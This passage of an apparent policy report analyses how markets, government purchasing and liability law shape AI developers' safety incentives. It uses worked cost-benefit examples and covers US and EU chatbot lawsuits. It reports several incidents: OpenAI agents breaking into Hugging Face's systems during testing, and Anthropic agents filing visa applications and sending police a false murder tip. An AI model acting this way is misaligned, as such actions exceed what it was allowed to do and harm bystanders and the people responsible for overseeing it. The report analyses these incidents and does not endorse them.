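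The evidence on funding is just as hard to interpret. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In October it cut its target to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). It had reportedly raised $11 billion at that valuation by early November, and in December it extended a $20 billion round that it was struggling to close, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026). If the attack explained the whole cut, it would have taken about 11% off the company's value. Ehsan instead points to a gap between OpenAI's growth story and investors' appetite. Investors were still willing to put billions into the company three months after the attack, and nobody has shown whether they demanded a discount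 because of it.

Each of the three conditions was weak in this case. Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander, so it could not punish OpenAI by taking its business elsewhere. It asked for $100 million of computing power and full records of what the agents had done, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

Customers also depended on OpenAI for much of what they knew. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, six days at its offices and limited their investigation to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not disclose until late September that it had notified "dozens of third parties" about other possible harm by its models, according to *OpenAI's epic meltdown* (Marcus, 2026). A business that reviewed its supplier in August could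 not have taken this into account. It might not have found an obviously safer supplier either, since SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* noted that Anthropic had an incident of its own.

*OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (eWEEK, 2026) reported that after the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. The lost time may be a significant loss in a close race, but OpenAI imposed the delay on itself.

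### Investors and staff

Investors have some reason to care about safety, because an accident can destroy the value of their shares. But they can lose no more than they invested, so a disaster that does far more damage than the company is worth hurts them no more than one that just bankrupts it. They also gain if the company wins the market by moving fast.

Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company, has had no trouble attracting investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public after two consecutive profitable quarters, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). But investors may be paying for its growth rather than its caution. Investors' clearest support for a developer's restrictions came in Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon, where Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and others filed a brief supporting the company, according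 to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Several of these investors pursue social goals as well as profit, so their support is poor evidence of what other investors think.

Staff know much more than customers or investors about how a developer works, and they are hard to replace. Karpf mentions advertised salaries of around $400,000 for entry-level jobs at Anthropic, and pay packages of eight or nine figures for top engineers at its competitors. A developer that cuts safety to move faster loses some of that speed if it drives these people away.

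In 2026 employees used this position mainly to speak out. The *Pacing the Frontier* petition asked governments to act, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape its wording, so it was not simply a revolt against employers. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in its case against the Pentagon. These actions show what some staff want, but not how many would change jobs to get it. Companies can also discourage criticism. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and staff who own shares in their employer have a financial reason to keep quiet.

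### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government buys on behalf of the public, so it could pay for protection that private buyers ignore. It can also refuse to buy because of a supplier's restrictions. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went further and tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers.

Anthropic's terms for military customers barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary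 Pete Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government uses to exclude suppliers that might expose it to spying or sabotage.

The consequences spread beyond the military. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The model had not changed, but these customers reacted within weeks to a threat to their own business. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

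The Pentagon justified the designation in a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during military operations and had asked for a role in approving them. Thayer (2026) argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with President Trump, that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the armed forces face uncertainty if a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

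Anthropic replied that its limits existed only in the contract, and that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

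The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, though it accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported. One of the two judges in the majority had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at an earlier hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

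On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute was about permitted uses rather than the amount of safety testing, but it shows how exposed a developer can be when it alone holds to a limit. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The limits were meant to protect people who were not the customer, such as Americans under surveillance. An ordinary buyer that disliked the limits could have withdrawn only its own business. A developer considering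 similar limits now has to allow for losing other customers too, at least while the appeals court's ruling stands.

Technical strength can reduce that exposure. In April 2026, while the dispute was in court, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

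### Do public safety ratings change what companies do?

Ratings could help buyers who cannot judge safety for themselves. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded nine companies from A+ to F.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
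|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F |

If low grades embarrassed companies into improving, grades should rise over time. Of the eight companies in both editions, one received a higher grade in the second, four received a lower one and three received the same. This is only a rough test. The institute added two indicators and the experts could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, so a company's grade can change even if its conduct does not.

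If the grades improved any developer's safety practices, Meta's are the most likely case. Meta published a more detailed safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth, although it gained at least one of those places because xAI fell. However, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated their frameworks in this period. The institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching, and these may explain the changes better than the grades do.

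Even the four highest-rated companies weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. A rating has little commercial effect unless customers use it, and an overall grade may not cover what a customer needs to know. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely an individual model performs. A business could reasonably choose a lower-rated company's model if that model did better in the business's own tests.

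### Can safety become a ground of competition?

Amodei has long argued that a careful developer can start a "race to the top". In his account, one company gains customers, staff or public approval by adopting a safety practice, and its rivals copy the practice so that they do not look worse. The first company loses its advantage, but the whole industry has a higher standard. Some of this has happened. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months.

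Companies can copy a safety framework more easily than they can copy the work behind it. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Imitation can also lower standards. Once one company makes its promise to pause depend on what competitors do, as Anthropic did, the others have less reason to keep an unconditional promise.

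Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is sincere, but argues that it comes second to commercial ambition and that the rules Amodei proposes would all benefit Anthropic. In September 2026, for example, Amodei called on frontier developers to give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Karpf doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. If they earned much less than the staff around them, they would be tempted to apply for jobs at the company, and if the company's backers matched staff salaries, the evaluators would depend on those backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. Bank supervisors also work inside the companies they watch, but the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines.

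Even if his objection is right, developers could still race to the top in qualities that customers experience themselves, such as security, privacy and reliability. A developer that leaks a client's data may lose that client. The case for a race to the top is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because the benefits of care go mostly to people other than the customers, and customers cannot verify them. Anthropic's commercial success does not settle whether customers reward care, because they may choose its products for other reasons.

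### Making safety visible to buyers

Disclosure, whether required by law or voluntary, is the simplest remedy. In theory, voluntary disclosure can spread by itself if buyers treat silence as a bad sign. The safest developer publishes its test results, the next safest does the same so that buyers do not confuse it with less safe developers, and so on. This works only if buyers notice who is silent and can compare what the others publish. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, so fear of looking bad was evidently not enough to persuade them.

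Certification saves buyers from interpreting technical reports. An independent body tests a developer against a standard, and the buyer needs to know only whether the developer passed. The certificate's value depends on how often careless developers fail. Suppose half of all developers are careful and 95% of them pass. If 60% of careless developers also pass, a certificate raises a buyer's confidence that a developer is careful from 50% to only 61%. If only 10% of careless developers pass, confidence rises to 90%. A certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, so its strictness may depend on who pays it and who can dismiss it. Insurers have a stronger reason to be strict, because they pay for the accidents they cover.

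Even a certificate that perfectly identified safer developers would not make buyers pay for safety that protects other people. A government can still give developers a reason to earn the certificate by refusing to buy from those that lack it. The US government already does this for security. Before the dispute, Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to qualify for classified work, and Claude received the highest level of cloud security certification for unclassified information. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also tested each new Claude model before approving it for use. A government could add tests for catastrophic risks to such checks.

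The same purchasing power can weaken safety limits. In January 2026, before the break with Anthropic, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Developers bidding for those contracts can still compete on how reliable their models are, but not on which lawful uses they refuse.

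## How does legal liability change a developer's choices?

Customers rarely pay for safety that protects other people, but those people can sue if they are harmed. Liability law makes a developer count that harm among its own costs, as long as the victims can prove their case and the developer can pay. How careful the developer becomes depends on what victims have to prove and how much it loses to its rivals by being careful.

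### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

A company is negligent if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under a test that the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Juries seldom do this calculation, but it is a useful guide to developers' incentives. A developer that takes every precaution the test requires is not liable for negligence, even if an accident still happens.

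Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of tiger owners, who in many places are liable for anyone the animal hurts. Victims don't have to show what the company should have done differently, which helps them when only the developer knows how it built and tested a model. The developer is also liable for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. This gives it a reason to look for safety methods that no court would yet require, or to hold back a model whose remaining risk outweighs its profit.

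Product liability makes producers legally responsible for harm caused by defective products. In California, for example, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Lawyers call this strict liability because the victim does not have to prove carelessness, but weighing a design's risks against its benefits is close to the negligence test. The main difference is that the court examines the product instead of the company's conduct. Skipping a safety test is not itself a defect, so the victim has to point to a flaw in the model. Product liability therefore encourages testing only because tests find flaws.

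### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 3% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. A $40 million test would cut that chance to 1%, reducing expected harm from $150 million to $50 million. Because the test costs less than the $100 million reduction in expected harm, skipping it would be negligent under a cost-benefit standard. The developer's own expected costs depend on the liability rule.

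| Rule | Cost if it runs the test ($ million) | Cost if it skips the test ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 40 | 0 |
| Negligence | 40 | 150 |
| Strict liability | 90 | 150 |

Either kind of liability makes testing the cheaper choice. Under negligence, victims bear the $50 million of expected harm that remains after the test, while under strict liability the developer bears it. This difference can determine whether the developer releases the model. If the model would earn $80 million before testing and liability costs, releasing it after the test earns the developer $40 million under negligence but loses $10 million under strict liability. Shelving the model is the right decision if its total value to everyone is $80 million, but not if users would gain much more than they pay.

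The negligence row assumes that a developer that skipped the test pays for every accident, including those the test would not have prevented. A court might well decide this way, because claimants in civil cases usually have to show only that the test would more likely than not have prevented the accident, and it would have prevented two in three.

All these figures assume that victims sue, win and recover everything they lost. If they recover less than 40% of their losses under strict liability, the test saves the developer less than the $40 million it costs. Slow courts also weaken the incentive to test, because a company that discounts future costs by 20% a year values $100 million of damages due in five years at about $40 million today.

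If the test also delays the release and the developer loses $500 million in profit to its rivals, testing costs it $540 million under negligence and $590 million under strict liability. Skipping the test still costs $150 million, so even a company liable for all the harm would skip it. Under negligence, a court would have to award more than $18 billion for a $5 billion harm to make testing the less expensive choice, because 3% of $18 billion is $540 million. US courts can add punitive damages to compensation, but generally only when a company's conduct was worse than careless.

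Liability still changes what developers want as a group. Suppose two developers are in this position and, if only one tests, it loses $500 million to the other. With no liability, they do best if neither tests. Under strict liability, each bears a cost of $90 million if both test and $150 million if neither tests, yet each is still better off skipping the test whatever the other does. Liability has replaced a shared interest in neglecting safety with a prisoner's dilemma. This is a kind of progress, because both developers would now gain from a rule requiring both to test.

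The example bears on a dispute over whether AI needs safety regulation. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* reported that in September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told AI companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Sacks could be right about risks where the expected damages exceed what a company gains by hurrying. In the example, negligence law alone is enough unless the delay costs more than $110 million.

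### Should courts count the profit lost to rivals?

If a court counts the $500 million as a cost of the test, the test costs $540 million and saves only $100 million, so skipping it is reasonable. The law would then require less care as the race grew fiercer, and every developer could use the speed of the others as an excuse.

The best reason to leave the loss out is that much of it is a transfer from one company's shareholders to another's, which leaves society about as rich as before. The harm that the test prevents is a real loss, so a court that weighed the two against each other would be accepting injuries to the public for the sake of how companies divide profits.

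Some of the loss may be real, however, because users have to wait for a better model or settle for a worse one from a rival. In the example, skipping the test is justified if these costs exceed $60 million, or 12% of the lost profit. A developer could also argue that its customers will go to a rival that tests even less, so a delay would move the danger instead of removing it. This may be true of a single company, but a court that accepted the argument from one developer would have to accept it from all of them, and then none would test.

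Courts therefore have grounds to count costs to users but not sales lost to competitors. They would have trouble separating the two, and doing so would not always change what developers do. Suppose the whole loss is a transfer to competitors. If it is below $60 million, the developer runs the test whether or not the court counts the loss. If it is above $110 million, the developer skips the test and accepts the risk of paying damages. The court's treatment of the loss affects the developer's choice only between these amounts.

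### The law in the European Union

The EU has rewritten its product liability law to include software. The new directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. People harmed by a defective AI product can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

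Claimants must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult with a neural network. The directive makes this easier. If a company fails to comply with a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or the link between defect and harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

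A developer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The defence fails if published research could have revealed the defect, even if the developer didn't know about that research.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with the bank JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses their money. The directive therefore gives sellers a reason to choose a safer underlying model, though only for the kinds of harm it covers. Companies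 cannot claim under the directive, so it would not help a business in Hugging Face's position.

Those other claims depend on each country's law, under which victims often have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help them, through court-ordered disclosure and a presumption that a developer's fault had caused what the AI did. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, and that the centre-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI safety law, was enough. Reviving the old proposal would make negligence easier to prove, but it would not introduce strict liability.

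### The chatbot cases in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so judges are applying older rules to AI case by case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed her claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability to continue. Conway dismissed the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

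Companies have long argued that software is a service or a form of speech, and so falls outside product liability. Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product as far as the claims concerned its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A victim can therefore sue over a missing age check or a design that encourages dependence, but not over an offensive opinion alone. Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticised that part of the ruling as cursory.

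The ruling assumed Garcia's allegations were true and decided only that the case could go ahead. The parties settled in early 2026, before trial, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and it does not bind other judges. Settlements compensate families sooner but leave other developers with less guidance about what the law requires.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The parents make a cost-benefit argument much like Hand's, alleging that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Using a precaution that a company already owns adds little expense, so leaving it out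 is harder to defend.

The parents also allege that OpenAI launched GPT-4o early to beat a Google announcement and squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. If a jury accepts this, competitive pressure will count against the company rather than excuse its conduct.

In February 2026 a California judge grouped the Raine case with other suits against OpenAI in the Superior Court's order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The judge put the twelve cases on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Lawyers filed four more cases in October and expected them to join the group. Frontier developers can release several models in the time it takes such a case to reach trial.

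A developer has stronger defences when a user harms somebody else. One woman alleges that ChatGPT helped the man who killed her husband in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts agree, developers will have less reason to prevent misuse than to protect their own users.

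Courts can also order a company to act before more harm occurs. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man accused of using ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). A court can issue such an order whether or not damages would outweigh profits, but someone first has to know about the danger and bring it to court.

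### The states' lawsuits over safety claims

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, arguing that it presented its products as safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence, feeding delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

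Deception claims affect cooperation differently from injury claims, because they penalise a company for not doing what it promised. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. If courts punish broken pledges, developers have more reason to believe each other's pledges. But developers can also avoid the penalty, perhaps on their lawyers' advice, by promising less or by making vague or conditional pledges, which are safer in court but tell rivals little.

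### Harm to bystanders from AI agents

Product liability fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because OpenAI was testing the agents rather than selling them, and the victim was another company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, filed the first lawsuit over the attack in September 2026 under California's computer-access law. It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

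Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). At the Senate hearing Liu covered, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might all apply to such cases. But he expected confusing case law, and noted that many criminal statutes require proof of human intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

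US courts already impose strict liability for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous even with reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because no precaution can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. This approach would protect bystanders and could cover testing as well as sales. Its weakness is that "advanced AI" covers many uses, most of them unlike blasting, so a court would have to decide which are dangerous enough, perhaps by considering whether an agent can carry out cyberattacks without human help. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models have that ability.

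Congress could settle some of these questions. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law, according to the website AI Standard of Care. A year later, Hawley again argued for liability at the Senate hearing, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Senators from both parties argued there that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by their agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

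Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot supervise its use or charge for the risk. A developer that sells access to businesses may prefer to run the service itself if it has to pay for their mistakes.

### What companies changed after families sued

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including its blocking of harmful content and users' access to emergency services. It introduced parental controls the following month. In November 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, an expensive change for a company with many young users.

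The lawsuits probably contributed, but other pressures arrived at the same time. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them in October. The deaths had also attracted heavy publicity. Comparing these companies with similar ones that nobody had sued would show the effect of liability more clearly.

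The changes made chatbots safer for vulnerable users, but there is less evidence that the lawsuits slowed the race. More than a year after the Raines sued, the states were still accusing OpenAI of rushing releases without enough safety testing. That is an allegation, but it fits the worked example, in which a company will pay for a cheap safeguard but won't accept an expensive delay. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face attack may be an exception, but it came before the campaign group sued, so if liability influenced the decision, it must have been through the fear of lawsuits.

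Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and began looking for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform would close if no bid allowed it to continue. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property. The company's statement does not separate the cost of the lawsuits from its other troubles. Bankruptcy can frighten other developers into taking more care, but it also shows that liability is limited by what a company owns.

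US courts generally don't let accident victims use a company's later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise delay repairs. California's courts have admitted such evidence in strict product liability cases since 1974. They reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place.

### Shared standards and industry custom

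Developers that agree on a safety standard also help courts decide what reasonable care means. Suppose several of them run the $40 million test before every release. If another developer skips the test and someone is harmed, the victim can show that the test was practical and that competitors thought it worthwhile. Skipping the test therefore becomes more expensive as more developers adopt it, which lowers the gain from defecting. Careful developers also benefit, because meeting a respected standard is good evidence of care, though usually not a complete defence.

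Liability for negligence encourages precautions only if courts require enough care. If no developer runs a particular safety test, and courts accept common practice as reasonable, developers aren't liable for skipping it and the public bears the risk. Developers would even have a reason not to be the first to adopt an expensive precaution, because doing so would show that it was feasible.

In 1932, Judge Learned Hand decided a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand ruled that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care and that courts ultimately decide what care is required. Under this principle, a frontier AI developer could not defend itself merely by showing that it was as careful as its rivals. This matters because some developers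 now tie their safety commitments to what competitors do.

To find a whole industry careless, judges need a source of knowledge other than the industry's own practice. In the T.J. Hooper case, which involved tugboats without working radios, they could see that a radio was cheap and useful. It is much harder to judge whether a particular test would have revealed a dangerous ability in an AI model, and most of the people who know work for the developers. Courts may therefore rely on industry standards even when the law does not require it. Precise standards that outsiders helped to write would help judges more than the loose frameworks that many developers have published.

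### Does fear of lawsuits stop developers sharing information?

Rival developers can avoid repeating each other's accidents by sharing reports of what went wrong, but those reports can also become evidence in lawsuits. The states suing OpenAI cite its admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and they cite whistleblowers to argue that it knew about dangers in its products. Iowa has added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

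Internal warnings carry a similar risk. In the Garcia case, the plaintiff alleged that Google employees had raised concerns in 2021 about how users might interpret a chatbot's words. Judge Conway held that this could support an inference that Google knew the later Character.AI product was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a court cannot consider evidence of what Google did to correct the problem at this stage of a case. A company could conclude that its staff should write down fewer warnings, which would make its products more dangerous.

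Suppose that sharing an incident report would prevent $100 million of expected harm at other companies but add $10 million to the reporting company's expected damages. The company would have a financial reason to withhold the report, even though the public would benefit from it. Rivals may not welcome the report either, because under the EU directive, published knowledge of a defect makes it harder for any developer to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

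There is little direct evidence that this fear has silenced AI developers. Senator Andy Kim told the Senate hearing that many incidents involving agents may never become public, but he did not attribute this to liability. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic told the governments concerned months after the events, but Kahn reports that the company seems to have found out only recently, while searching old logs.

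Lawsuits can also reveal information that developers kept private. US claimants can demand internal documents before a trial, and in the EU a company that withholds evidence risks having its product presumed defective. A developer that knows about a danger and doesn't warn people may face larger damages later. So although liability discourages voluntary reports, it also forces developers to disclose some information, usually years after rivals could have learned from it.

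Air safety law offers a way to encourage reporting while keeping companies liable. When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash, claimants cannot use its report on the probable cause in a suit for damages, but they can prove the same facts with other evidence. A similar rule for AI incidents would reduce the legal risk of reporting them openly and still let victims sue.

Governments can also make disclosure compulsory. After Anthropic's announcement, the White House ordered frontier developers to report known incidents with rogue agents immediately and to help any organisation affected. Because the order covers only known incidents, a company can still choose how hard to look for them, and Anthropic had incidents to report because it searched its logs.

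## Can liability and insurance deter harms too large for any company to pay for?

Liability can make a developer careful only up to the amount it can pay. A company that owes more in damages than it owns is judgment-proof, meaning that it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest of the loss. Frontier developers could be judgment-proof because the worst accidents they might cause would cost more than any company is worth.

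### The judgment-proof problem

Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. Suppose carelessness raises the chance of a $50 billion accident from 1% to 5%. The expected harm rises by $2 billion (4% of $50 billion), and a company that can pay in full expects to bear the full increase. A company that can pay only $20 billion expects to bear $0.8 billion of it (4% of $20 billion).

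In the earlier worked example, cooperation could be worthwhile only if the expected penalty exceeded $1 billion. An expected penalty of $2 billion is high enough, but one of $0.8 billion leaves the developers in a prisoner's dilemma. They could escape it only if each had more than $25 billion to lose.

These figures assume strict liability. Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing. Taking care would save the company its whole expected payment of $1 billion (5% of $20 billion). That is more than the $0.8 billion it would save under strict liability, but still not enough to make care worthwhile in the example.

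A judgment-proof company may also take on projects it should avoid altogether. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. A developer could likewise release a model whose expected harm outweighs its benefits, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

Some developers can pay much more than $20 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a stock market listing, put Anthropic's funds at $131 billion. That would cover a $50 billion accident, but Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the money.

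Even $131 billion gives little protection against rarer, larger disasters. If carelessness raised the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.5%, expected harm would rise by $4 billion, but a company with $131 billion would expect to pay only about $0.5 billion more.

### Harm that nobody can trace and courts that no longer exist

Victims can collect from even a rich company only if they prove that it caused the harm. An attacker who uses AI to help shut down a power grid may use several models as well as published research, and may delete the records. A developer can then argue that the attack would have succeeded without its model.

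Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that companies that escape identification and companies that cannot pay have the same reason to be careless, since both expect to bear less than the full harm. If victims could prove their case after only half of all accidents, the expected penalty in the example would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion for a company that can pay in full, and from $0.8 billion to $0.4 billion for one that cannot. A court could offset this by doubling the damages, but doing so would not affect a company that already owes more than it has.

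The worst catastrophes might leave no working courts, and human extinction would leave no claimants. Liability for damages, however large, gives a developer no financial reason to avoid a catastrophe if no court could award those damages afterward.

### Punitive damages for accidents that could have been worse

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, US law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. He observes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters that could not feasibly be compensated. Under his proposal, when a smaller, related accident occurs, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe the same conduct could have caused.

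Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, for an expected harm of $1 billion. No developer could pay $1 trillion in damages. But if the same conduct also carries a 1 in 10 chance of an accident whose victims a court can compensate, damages of $10 billion per accident would make the developer expect to pay the same $1 billion. A large developer could pay $10 billion.

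OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face could have tested this approach. OpenAI could easily have paid ordinary compensation, but under Weil's proposal, a court would also consider how likely the same failure of control had been to cause far greater harm.

#### Would developers prevent only the small accidents?

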